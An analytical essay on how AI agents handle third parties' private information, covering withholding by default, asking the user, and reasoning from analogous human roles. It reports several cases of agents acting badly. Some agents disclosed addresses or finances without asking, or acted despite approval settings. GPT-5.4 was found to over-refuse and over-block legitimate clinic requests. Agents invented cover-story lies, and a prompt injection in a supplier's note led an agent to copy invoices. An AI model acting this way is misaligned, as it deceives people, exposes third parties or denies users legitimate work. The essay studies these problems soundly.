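An agent that withholds by default passes on personal information only if a norm or instruction clearly permits it. This is similar to default deny in computer security, where a firewall blocks every connection that isn't on a list of allowed ones. The agent doesn't have to judge whether a new flow of information would be good. If the agent planning the reunion finds no norm that lets it tell its user about Daniel's apparent dementia, it doesn't tell them.

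### Four versions of the rule

The rule could forbid an agent to infer, store, use or disclose a fact. A ban on inferring would protect Daniel best, but a language model can hardly follow it, because it has no separate step for deciding whether to draw a conclusion from what it reads. To find out whether Daniel is free in May, the model has to read the messages in which he confuses names.

It is also hard to check whether a model has obeyed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the neurons behind a model's inferences about its user, such as those involved in guessing someone's gender from a liking for the gym. Other researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers that read an attribute from a model's internal activity. Probes published in 2024 identified users' age, gender, education and social class with 94% to 98% accuracy. But *How High Is 0.6?*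 (2026) found that a classifier given only the words of the conversations scored 92% to 98%, so the probes may have detected the users' wording rather than any conclusion the model had drawn. An agent can still obey a weaker rule against seeking sensitive conclusions that its task doesn't need.

"Do not store" is easier, because a developer can prevent an agent from writing certain things to its memory. But the agent may form the same suspicion again whenever it rereads the messages.

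A "do not use" rule is too broad, since it would stop the agent from quietly choosing a restaurant near Daniel's home. Using information is also hard to separate from disclosing it when the agent works on the web. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) describes a user who wants glucose test strips and whose emails also mention a divorce. If the agent clicks on a filter labelled "Recently Divorced", the shop can learn about the divorce even though the agent never typed the word. In 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay, agents revealed irrelevant facts about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through text.

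"Do not disclose" is the most feasible version of withholding by default. Most disclosures happen through an identifiable action, such as sending an email or submitting a form, and software can inspect that action before it takes effect. This check can miss what an agent's clicks reveal, and it doesn't prevent the agent from treating someone unfairly because of what it inferred about them.

### The case for withholding

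An agent that withholds information can usually disclose it later, but it can't take back a disclosure. If Daniel's friends hear that he may have dementia, they will remember it even if a doctor then finds that he was only short of sleep.

Third parties also have no say in the decision. The user can change her agent's settings or stop using it, but Daniel doesn't even know that it has read his messages. He would probably object if he knew, and a default in his favour partly makes up for his inability to do so.

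The agent also has no authority to invent norms. People arrive at norms by living with one another, objecting and sometimes changing their minds. If an agent decides that it may tell a person's friends about a suspected illness, it applies a rule that none of them has accepted. Agents built on the same model could make that same choice in millions of inboxes, while a tactless friend affects only one circle of friends.

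Nobody agreed to a rule of silence either, but silence leaves Daniel and his friends roughly where they were before software could read fifteen years of messages at once, which gives people time to work out what they want.

### How sure an agent has to be

The rule requires a norm to permit a flow "clearly", which a calculation can make more precise. Let *p* be the probability that the flow is inappropriate, *B* the benefit if it is appropriate and *H* the harm if it isn't. If withholding has a value of zero, the expected value of disclosing is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, which is positive only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*).

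The values of *B* and *H* in this table are purely illustrative.

| Benefit *B* | Harm *H* | Disclose only if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 99.0% |

When the possible harm is 20 times the benefit, the agent has to be more than 95% sure that the flow is appropriate before sharing. Few flows without a norm would meet that standard, so the agent should nearly always withhold. In the last row, the agent should nearly always share. On this reasoning, withholding is a good default only where the likely harm is much greater than the benefit.

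Where no norm exists, there may be no fact about whether a flow is appropriate, so *p* is better read as the chance that well-informed people would find the flow unjustified. Agents have no track record of estimating that chance, which makes the formula hard to apply. The formula also weighs the user's benefit against Daniel's harm as if one person received both. A small convenience for her doesn't compensate him, which is a reason to give extra weight to harm to third parties.

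Doubt about whether information is true mostly lowers *B*, the benefit of sharing it. If the agent's suspicion has only a 10% chance of being right, sharing it offers about a tenth of the benefit, but a false suspicion can still do harm.

### When silence does the harm

Contextual integrity gives little support to withholding by default. According to Nissenbaum, "there is no presumption in favor of hoarding, holding, or stopping flow." Her presumption in favour of entrenched norms does not apply where no such norm exists, so the case for withholding there has to be based on the risks of disclosure.

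An agent cannot justify withholding information just because a flow of information has no precedent. Nissenbaum originally compared each new practice with the one it replaced, but she later accepted that people can evaluate a new flow without such a comparison.

Suppose a man asks his agent to collect receipts from his doctors for an insurance claim. His cardiologist has prescribed a nitrate for chest pain. Another clinic has prescribed sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, and he has told nobody about it. Together, the two medicines can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. He uses two pharmacies, and each doctor can see only their own records, so only the agent has seen both prescriptions.

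The man gave the agent access so it could get the receipts, and nobody asked it to review his medicines. There is no established rule for software that notices a drug interaction while filing a claim. An agent that strictly followed the default would file the claim without mentioning the interaction, and the man might die.

A defender of the default could reply that a norm does exist, because anyone who sees a person in danger should warn them. That is probably right, but the default then depends heavily on how well the agent searches for norms. For example, an agent that looked only for rules about insurance paperwork would miss this one.

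Evaluating the flow directly clearly favors warning the man. He has an overwhelming interest in the warning, it leaves the decision to him, and it serves the purposes of healthcare. The information is about him, and he already knows about both prescriptions, so he would learn only that they interact. If *B* is 100 and *H* is 1, the agent should tell him unless it is at least 99% sure that doing so would be inappropriate. Even if the agent had only a 10% chance of being right about the interaction, *B* would be 10 and the threshold would still be about 91%.

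A false alarm could also do harm, because he might stop taking his heart medicine. The agent should name the two medicines, say that it could be wrong, and urge him to speak to a pharmacist or doctor before he takes them together or stops either one. It should do this in a private chat, because a notification might also appear on the family's tablet.

Telling the cardiologist would be a different information flow from warning the man. He chose not to mention the sildenafil, and once warned, he can raise it himself. The agent has even less reason to tell his wife, so withholding is a sensible default towards everyone except him.

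The rule works better if it exempts information that goes only to the person it is about. People don't always want to hear what an agent has noticed, though, and the woman whose assistant reminded her of a winter of depression might have preferred silence. But she can tell the assistant not to do it again, whereas Daniel can't give instructions to his friends' agents.

### What restriction costs and saves

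An agent that never disclosed anything would get a perfect score on a test that counted only leaks. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) also counts wrongful refusals as errors. In its simulated conversations, one model holds a piece of private information and another asks for it. For example, a shop's delivery team may ask for a buyer's address after a sale, but an employee in marketing has no right to it. An agent that always withheld would be right in three of the four types of conversation and always wrong in the fourth, where the requester is entitled to the information.

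In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) measured both kinds of error with a test called AgentCIBench. Each of its 117 scenarios gives an agent a task and a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps. The agent's output must include some items and leave out others. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send someone called Nora the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update. The model sent all twelve, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner.

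Of the 15 agents tested, 12 leaked something in more than half of the scenarios. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the software that generated the scenarios searched for ones that caused leaks. Comparisons between agents are more informative. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.7%, but GPT-5.4's rate was that low partly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks, while Claude refused 1.7%. When GPT-5.4 attempted a task, it chose poorly what to share and leaked 32.4% of the time. It included everything required in only 44.4% of scenarios, compared with 81.2% for Claude.

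Two other studies tested restrictions on agents that handle email and documents. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office tasks in which an agent has to pass on essential information and leave out sensitive material. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) had agents plan each disclosure before acting. The agent considers what every recipient already knows and could infer, then goes ahead, blocks the action or consults the user. It blocks high-risk flows of information about third parties, however useful. The table shows each measure before and after the restriction.

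| Restriction | Leaks | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient and the norms that apply before writing (Goel and Gurevych) | 51.7% → 16.2% of attempted tasks | 63.2% → 86.3% of tasks |
| Have a separate model redact each draft (Goel and Gurevych) | 37.7% → 10.2% of all tasks | 63.3% → 22.5% of tasks |
| Tell GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information (Fu and colleagues) | 27.8% → 21.3% of cases | 93.0% → 81.0% of essential items |
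| Tell GPT-5 to reason about sender and recipient (Fu and colleagues) | 27.8% → 22.1% of cases | 93.0% → 84.9% of essential items |
| Plan disclosures, Gemini 3.8 Flash (Staab and colleagues) | 47.1% → 24.9% of task sequences | 0.970 → 0.942 average score |
| Plan disclosures, DeepSeek V3.2 (Staab and colleagues) | 85.4% → 30.2% of task sequences | 0.902 → 0.716 average score |

Restriction reduced leaks in every row, but the amount of useful work lost varied widely. The redacting model reduced useful work the most because it had no information about the task and removed items the recipient needed. Agents that considered the recipient lost much less, and in AgentCIBench they even completed more tasks. One likely reason is that some of those agents had been refusing tasks, and considering the recipient gave them a way to finish. The office documents in CI-Work mixed sensitive and essential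 material, which made the two harder to separate.

Much of the lost work did not improve privacy. When Staab and colleagues compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without planning, the planning introduced 240 new task failures, 201 of them on tasks where neither version had leaked anything. Usually the agent had left out a necessary detail or entered something wrongly. A plain instruction to preserve privacy had even worse results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average score for useful work dropped from 0.846 to 0.759 while the share of tasks without a leak stayed at about 88%.

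Restricting what an agent sees can also help it. Roh and colleagues found that task success rose by up to 17.9% when they removed irrelevant personal facts before the agent started. But they already knew which facts were irrelevant. If someone had trimmed the man's medical records to the receipts, the agent would never have seen the two prescriptions.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

Models apply these restrictions unreliably, so some researchers would take the decision away from them. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between an assistant and a clinic's documents. The gate is ordinary software that follows a policy written by people. Each document has a label for how sensitive it is and which roles may receive it. A nurse's assistant can open a patient's chart only if nurses may see that kind of document and the patient is assigned to that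 nurse. The gate denies all other requests, and because it doesn't process their wording, a persuasive request can't get an exception.

In a test with 105 invented documents and 24 people, the gate handled all 2,520 possible requests as the policy required. This shows that the software worked, but it doesn't show whether the policy was good.

Thornton and colleagues then had language models write the labels. Depending on the model, the gate now wrongly released 9 to 64 documents and wrongly blocked 26 to 100 requests. GPT-5.4 caused the fewest wrongful releases but the most wrongful blocks. Its labels denied 39% of the 259 legitimate requests, and a default this cautious can seriously obstruct a clinic.

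The models were fairly good at judging how sensitive a document was, matching the human label 78% to 86% of the time, but they matched the list of permitted roles as little as 23% of the time. Some of those mismatches might be reasonable disagreements, since the human labels came from a single annotator. But when the same model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the gate's decisions changed. Thornton and colleagues argue that a document's content doesn't determine who should receive it, and that an accountable person has to decide.

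A gate like this suits a clinic, where somebody has the authority to write the policy. It helps less in a norm gap because it controls documents and doesn't check the conclusions an agent draws from them. The woman planning the reunion is allowed to read all of Daniel's messages, so the gate would let her agent read them too, and it wouldn't check the agent's suspicion because the suspicion would have no label.

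Catching the suspicion would take another check on what the agent sends. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) tests such checks on teams of agents that pass information to one another. A check on selected parts of the team's work preserved 84.4% to 98.8% of the team's usefulness without protection. When all of the work was checked, an average of 0.16 private items reached compromised agents instead of 0.35, but this could remove more useful information.

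### Declining to share without lying

An agent that withholds something may face questions about it. If the woman asks the agent whether it noticed anything odd about Daniel, answering "No" would be a lie, and she could no longer trust its other answers.

Lying works better in some respects. In *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote replies for users with something to hide, in 792 scenarios. The models left the private fact out, described it vaguely or invented a cover story, such as a training course to explain a request for time off. Replies with a cover story kept 98.5% of the usefulness of unprotected replies, while those that left the fact out kept 86.6%. Omissions and vague answers also sounded evasive. Two rounds of follow-up questions raised the rate at which another model could identify the exact fact by 8.3 percentage points for omissions, 11.8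 for vague answers and 3.9 for cover stories.

Xiao and colleagues deny that cover stories are deceptive. They argue that users are only managing what others learn about them, and that the recipient still gets everything they need to act. For example, they compare this to an employee calling a therapy session "a personal appointment". But that description is true, unlike a cover story about a training course that doesn't exist. They also say that agents should invent facts only about their own users, but one of their sample replies breaks this limit. When a user's partner asks about a colleague who was disciplined at work, the agent replies that the partner has mixed up the names and that another man, whom it invents, was responsible.

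An agent can refuse honestly if it gives the same answer whether or not it has noticed anything. It could answer the question about Daniel with, "I don't comment on people's health based on their messages. If you're worried about him, it would be best to talk to him." This is true even if the agent has a suspicion, and it doesn't reveal that suspicion. The US government has used a similar method since the 1970s, when the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had records about a secret ship, the *Glomar Explorer*.

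The method works only if the agent is consistent. If it says the other guests seem well but declines to discuss Daniel, the user will guess why. It has to decline to discuss anyone's health, even when the person is well, so the user also loses some harmless reassurance.

A refusal can also reveal the information it is meant to protect. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examined 895 trials in which someone tried to extract a protected value that a model had already seen. The value appeared in 52 of the final answers, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted the value while declining to give it. A reply such as "I can't discuss Daniel's dementia" would reveal the diagnosis in this way.

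Agents should also avoid claiming ignorance. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models asked about a user's demographic traits often answered that they had no access to personal data unless the user had shared it. That is misleading if the model has formed an impression, and developers can't easily tell whether it has. An agent can instead say "I don't share guesses about people's age or background", which is true either way as long as the agent doesn't share them.

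Leaving something out can also mislead. If the woman asks whether there is any reason not to invite Daniel to give a speech, "None" would be false. The agent could tell her that he is free that evening and suggest asking him whether he would like to speak. If she asks for a summary of everything important in the messages, it should tell her every time that its summaries leave out sensitive personal matters.

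These refusals apply to questions about other people. If the man with two prescriptions asks what his agent has concluded about his own health, the agent should tell him.

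## Asking the user

Suppose the agent planning the reunion notices that two guests, Priya and Tom, live in the same town. It could send Tom Priya's number so that they can share a car. Friends pass on numbers all the time, but Tom doesn't seem to have this one, and the agent can't tell why. If it withholds the number by default, the two travel separately. If it asks its user, she may know straight away that Tom has just lost his phone, or that Priya changed her number to stop him calling.

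User consultation is the rule that an agent unsure whether to share personal information should ask its user and follow the answer. The case for it depends on the claims that users know the people involved, including much that nobody wrote down, and that they bear some of the consequences. If the agent upsets the user's friend Priya, for example, the user may lose that friendship and so has a reason to answer carefully.

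### Forms of consultation

An agent can ask the user before each act, follow preferences she set in advance, or act first and report afterwards. Asking each time lets the agent use what she knows at that moment, but it interrupts her. Setting preferences in advance reduces the interruptions, but she has to do it before she knows what will come up.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems for agents. Some offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", some let users write rules in ordinary language, and some try to predict what users want. Michael and Roesner criticise systems that turn one decision into a lasting rule the user can't undo, because the decision may not suit later circumstances. For example, a user who lets her agent give a courier her address may not want the agent to share it with other strangers.

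Telling the user afterwards is enough when the user can undo what the agent did, for example by deleting a note it saved to its memory. It helps little once someone else has the information. Grok Bot offered to delete its post about Shane Mac's bank balances, but his colleagues had already read it.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked them to approve every action that needed a permission. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to approve or deny anything. Even users who choose to be asked can't always count on it. Claude once created an email draft without asking, although its "Needs approval" setting was on, and then explained that it had inferred permission from the researchers' request.

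### What a good answer adds

*Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gave three models short descriptions of information flows and asked whether each flow was appropriate. On a set of 986 cases, half of them appropriate, the models approved only 63% to 76% of the appropriate flows. They also filled gaps with assumptions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of an insurance agent sending clients' insurance information to a coworker over Slack because it assumed that the company had suitable security rules.

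The researchers then added a clarifying detail to each case. General background, such as an award the data subject had won, barely helped. Details that settled a privacy question improved precision (the share of approved flows that were appropriate) by up to 13.3% and recall (the share of appropriate flows that the models approved) by up to 22.3%. On the set of 986 cases, the most useful detail for all three models was whether the data subject had consented.

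A language model with access to the correct verdict wrote these details, but a real user may be mistaken or may not know whether anyone consented. The results therefore show how much a relevant and truthful answer helps, but not how often users would give one.

An agent also has to realise that it should ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

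### Consent from the wrong person

Consent from the person the information is about helped the models most, but that person is often not the user. If the brother's agent asks him whether it may tell his parents about his sister's divorce, he can say yes, but he can't consent for her.

Nissenbaum calls notice and choice a procedural approach to privacy because it allows any practice that the data subject was told about and could refuse. When the information is about somebody else, asking the user doesn't meet even that standard, because nobody has told that person or given them a chance to refuse.

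The brother's answer can still be useful evidence. His sister may have asked him to break the news to their parents, which would be a good reason to tell them. If he says only that it would save him an awkward phone call, the agent has learned nothing about whether she would mind.

People's limits also depend on their role in the exchange. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, had 169 people judge messages that disclosed something private, with each person acting as sender, data subject or recipient. The messages varied in how detailed they were and how easily a reader could identify the person. What people accepted depended on their role and whose information it was, and they tolerated identifying details less when an AI agent sent the message. One participant, as the data subject, would have let a friend's agent mention a recent trauma to a mutual friend in general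 terms, but rejected the more detailed versions. The agent's user, not knowing this limit, could easily have approved a detailed version.

### Questions that give the secret away

When an agent is unsure whether it should tell the user something, asking the user comes close to disclosing it. The agent can't ask the woman whether she wants to know that Daniel may have dementia, because asking would reveal it. Even "I noticed something about Daniel's health. Would you like to hear it?" would reveal most of it.

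A general question reveals nothing if the agent asks it before it has found anything. Before sequencing a patient's genome, doctors often ask whether the patient wants to hear about unrelated conditions. An agent could similarly ask every new user whether to mention possible health problems it notices in the user's own records. Asking the woman in advance whether she wants to hear about her friends' health wouldn't reveal anything either, but it wouldn't solve Daniel's problem, because she would be deciding what she may learn about him.

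Other people may see the agent's question. If "Shall I tell your landlord about the chemotherapy?" appears on a phone's lock screen or the family's tablet, anyone who reads it learns of the illness before the user has answered.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Websites have asked people for consent for decades, and people have mostly learned to click past the request. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found in 2010 that people tended to accept a consent dialog without thinking when it looked like familiar boilerplate. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 98% did not notice that its terms demanded their first-born child as payment.

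Agents can ask far more often than websites do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

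The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But incident reports suggest a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

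An agent also shouldn't learn its user's preferences by counting approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver work rather than what people want.

Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that standing preferences made the problem worse. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second saw only the actions a model referred to them. A third first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

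People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second. The 67% leaves out the most cautious people, because anyone who chose "never" wasn't asked. But even with everyone included, the agent got to read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people in the third group, compared with 12 of the 34 who decided on each action separately. People in the third group may have felt protected because they had already set rules. Fatigue doesn't explain the difference, since they saw fewer prompts than the first group.

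### Whether users can foresee the harm

Some users read the agent's question and still don't notice the privacy problem. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to a friend, and then showed them an agent's version that contained sensitive details. In one scenario, the agent's reply about a job opening revealed another candidate's traumatic experience. Nearly half (48%) preferred the agent's message or thought both messages were good.

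Participants later rated how harmful each disclosure was, and the harmful ones rose from 15.7% in the messages they had written to between 38.4% and 55.0% in those they were willing to send. The higher figure includes people who thought both messages were good. The models are old, and the researchers chose messages that leaked, so newer agents would probably present fewer bad drafts. But the study still shows that people can approve disclosures they would call harmful if someone pointed them out.

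Asking the user is more useful when the agent explains where the data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The request looks harmless because it doesn't mention where the file's contents came from.

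The researchers had 80 people make 960 decisions about requests like this, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
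| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the sample was small enough that the last difference could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as with the simplest one.

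### When asking is worth it

The formula for withholding can include these drawbacks. As before, *p* is the probability that a flow is inappropriate, *B* is its benefit if it is appropriate and *H* is its harm if it isn't. Let *c* be the burden of asking, and let *e* be the rate at which users approve flows they should refuse. If users approve every appropriate flow, asking is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *peH* − *c*. The benefit occurs whenever the flow is appropriate, the harm occurs only if the user approves an inappropriate flow, and the interruption burdens the user every time.

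With *B* = 1, *H* = 20, *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, asking is worth 0.7 − 4*e*. Withholding is worth zero, so asking is better only if *e* is below 17.5%. Disclosing without asking is worth −3.2.

The limit on *e* falls sharply as the flow becomes more doubtful. With the other values unchanged, it is 40% when *p* is 10% but only 4% when *p* is 50%. An agent that thinks a harmful flow is probably wrong therefore gains little by asking and should usually withhold the information. If the harm is only five times the benefit, however, the limit at *p* = 20% rises to 70%, and asking makes sense even with a fairly careless user.

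The measured rates are all above 17.5%. Hossain and colleagues got *e* down to 24% with their best prompt, Yan measured 40% when people decided on every action, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. These figures may overstate the problem for personal information, because none of the tests put anyone's real data at risk, and Yan's unrequested actions included a phone call to the airport that hardly anyone would mind. But users also refuse some appropriate flows, and these refusals aren't counted in the formula. If users refuse 14% of appropriate flows, as people did with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, the limit drops from 17.5% to about 15%.

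The rate is likely to be higher when the information is about a third party. The brother benefits from telling his parents about his sister's divorce, but she suffers most of the harm. He may not know why she has kept it quiet, and if he misjudges the situation, she may never find out who told them. The claim that users bear some of the consequences is therefore weakest for the people who most need protection.

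There is little direct evidence on whether users take extra care over other people's information. When participants in Yan's study decided on each of the agent's actions, they let it read private messages, which contain other people's words, exactly as often as bank transactions. This suggests they didn't, but the agent was only reading the messages, and people might be stricter about letting it pass them on.

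### A question that Muse should have asked

During the sale of Matt Robb's keyboard, Meta's agent Muse gave a buyer his home address without checking with him (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, October 2026; Grantham-Philips, October 2026). Asking him would have worked well here. The address was in a template Robb had written for replies to buyers. In another sale, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum price, an error Meta acknowledged.

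A norm already requires that the seller know the buyer is coming, so this wasn't a norm gap. But an agent can know that norm and still not know whether Robb will be at home. Muse could have asked, "A buyer has accepted your price and wants to collect the keyboard tonight. Shall I confirm and send your address?" The answer would have supplied the missing fact, and asking would have met the norm's condition by letting Robb know that someone was coming.

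The "always allow" permission Robb had given Muse couldn't replace asking him, because he gave it before there was a buyer or a time. The usual problems with asking hardly arose. Robb was both the user and the data subject, asking would not have revealed a secret to him, and a single sale needs only one such question. The possible harm was also serious because, as Robb pointed out, the stranger could have turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

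### When to ask, whom, and in what words

An agent should ask when the user probably knows something that would settle how to handle the information and a mistake would be hard to undo. It should keep such questions rare by following clear norms without asking and by combining related questions. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. That may be because a plan contains more to disagree with, but people can still read one question about an errand more carefully than thirty about its steps. If the user doesn't reply, the agent should leave the information out.

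The best person to ask is the one the information is about. If that person isn't the user, the agent can usually ask through the user, for example by suggesting that the brother ask his sister what she wants their parents to know. Sometimes asking would itself cause the harm. Daniel shouldn't learn that he may have dementia from a request for permission to tell his friends. The agent should then withhold the information, unless someone is in danger.

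The agent's question should name the recipient, the type of information and the likely consequence, with no more detail than the user needs to decide. If the user doesn't already know the information, the agent should ask only what it would have asked without finding it, so that the question doesn't hint at what it found.

| Purpose | Question that leaks | Question that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suitable restaurant | "Shall I tell the restaurant that Daniel gets confused?" | "Shall I ask all the guests whether they need anything from the restaurant?" |
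| Sharing cars | "Priya seems to be avoiding Tom. May I give him her number?" | "Shall I ask everyone whether they'd like to share a car, and swap numbers only between people who agree?" |
| Writing to a landlord, with the phone locked | "May I mention your chemotherapy?" | "I have a question about your letter. Please open the app to see it." |

Asking the first two questions also leaves the decision to the people it concerns. Daniel or his wife can tell the restaurant as much as they like, and Priya can keep her number from Tom without explaining why.

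## Reasoning from similar cases that have norms

Sometimes an agent can't ask what to do, because the user is asleep or the question would reveal the secret, and withholding the information would do harm. The agent then has to decide for itself whether the new flow of information is appropriate. People in that position usually think of a similar case they already know how to handle. An agent can do this deliberately through analogical reasoning. It finds the most similar flow that has a norm, checks how the two flows differ, and then applies the norm to the new one.

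### The steps

Suppose a couple ask their agent to arrange an interview with Elena, who has applied to look after their children. While checking her details, the agent notices that her CV lists a job at a nursery until 2024, but the nursery's website shows it closed in 2022. The agent also recognises her writing style in an anonymous forum, where she describes how her grown-up son stopped speaking to her. The agent has to decide whether to tell the couple about either.

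1. Describe each flow by its five parameters. The agent would be the sender, the couple the recipients and Elena the subject of both. The information types are her work history and a family quarrel. She gave the couple her CV to rely on, but she wrote the posts under another name.
2. Find the nearest flow that has a norm. Parents who hire a childminder phone her previous employers, and applicants expect them to.
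3. List the differences. The agent searched more widely than a referee check would, Elena didn't choose its sources, and she doesn't know what it found.
4. Ask whether any difference defeats the reason behind the norm. Parents may check references because children's safety can depend on things an interview doesn't reveal. The practice is fair to applicants because they know about it and can answer what it turns up.
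5. If no counterpart is close, fall back on the three-layer evaluation of interests, values and social purposes.

The date passes the fourth step because Elena offered it as a fact about her work and the couple can ask her about it at the interview, where she may explain that she mistyped it. The forum posts fail because they reveal nothing about how she treats other people's children, she had no reason to expect an employer to read them, and she can't correct a wrong match she doesn't know about. The agent should mention the date and leave out the posts.

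The fourth step is the most important, because counting similarities would give the wrong answer. Telling the couple about the posts has the same recipients, subject and purpose as an ordinary reference check. A difference matters only if it affects why people accept the norm, so it is irrelevant, for example, that the agent did its checking at three in the morning.

Some information flows have no close counterpart among cases that have norms. For example, a friend is not a good comparison for an assistant that could remind a woman of her depression a year later, so the assistant would have to evaluate that reminder directly.

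Reasoning from a similar case has some advantages over evaluating every flow of information directly. An existing norm already balances many interests, including some that the agent would overlook. People can also predict the result more easily, and somebody who disagrees can point to a difference between the cases that the agent missed. However, the method inherits any unfairness in the old norm, so the agent has to examine the reason for the norm as well as its wording.

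### Which human role to compare

Many analogies compare agents to people in particular jobs, and these analogies can lead to opposite conclusions about the same flow of information. This happens in the case of Daniel, whose messages made the agent planning the reunion suspect dementia.

| Role | Usual norm | Reason behind it | Tell the user about Daniel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Tells the employer what the letters contain, and tells nobody else | The employer could have read them | Yes |
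| Doctor | Tells the patient, and tells others only if the patient agrees | People need to be able to seek help safely | No |
| Librarian | Finds published material without asking why the reader wants it | People should be free to read and inquire | No answer, because the messages aren't published |
| Private investigator | Looks into people for clients who have a legitimate reason | Clients may need facts for a dispute or claim | Only if she had a strong reason to ask |

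The agent resembles a secretary in most respects. It works for the woman, reads her mail and organises her party. A secretary who thought an old friend sounded unwell would probably mention it, and the norm allows this because the employer could have seen the same thing in the letters. The woman, however, has read Daniel's messages for fifteen years and noticed nothing, so the agent would be giving her something closer to the result of a medical examination.

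The doctor is the better guide on whether to tell the woman. Daniel never consulted the agent, but that strengthens the reason for confidentiality, since a patient has at least agreed to be examined. The comparison is still incomplete, because a doctor would talk to Daniel, and a friend's agent has no good way to do that.

Librarians and investigators have different norms for handling a request about Ruth, the neighbour whose son may be alone on Thursday nights. A librarian would hand over the planning application and both newsletters without asking why, but an investigator should ask. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire bought a young woman's workplace address from an online investigation service and killed her as she left work. The state's supreme court held in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) that investigators must take reasonable care before they give a client information about someone, because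 stalking is a foreseeable risk. A librarian leaves readers to draw their own conclusions from the documents. An agent that reads all three and reports when the boy is alone has done an investigator's work, so it should follow the investigator's norm and ask why the user wants to know.

An agent may do a secretary's work and an investigator's within the same hour, so it has to judge which human role it resembles separately for each flow of information.

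### How American courts compared new technology with old

Judges have long reasoned by analogy about new technology, and they publish the comparisons they reject along with those they accept. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence. When police use a new device, courts first have to decide whether using it counts as a search.

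The Supreme Court case *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) concerned federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under hot lamps at his Oregon home. In 1992, they pointed a thermal imager at the house from a parked car and found that the garage roof and a side wall were unusually warm.

The government compared the scan to looking at a house from the street, because the imager detected only heat that had already left the building. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens added that any neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof, and that escaping heat is as public as the smell of cooking.

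The majority rejected that comparison and compared the scan to eavesdropping instead. In 1967 the Court had ruled against eavesdroppers who attached a listening device to the outside of a phone booth, even though the device picked up only sound that had reached the outside. The majority reasoned that if officers were free to measure escaping heat, they would also be free to record escaping sound. It therefore held that the scan of Kyllo's home was a search, because it revealed something about the inside that officers could otherwise have learned only by going in. Justice Antonin Scalia answered the point about snow by noting that, without the imager, nobody outside could have told how warm the rooms were that night.

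The quantity of information didn't matter in *Kyllo*. The thermal imager produced only crude pictures of warm and cool areas, but the majority wanted a rule that would also cover future devices able to show people moving behind walls.

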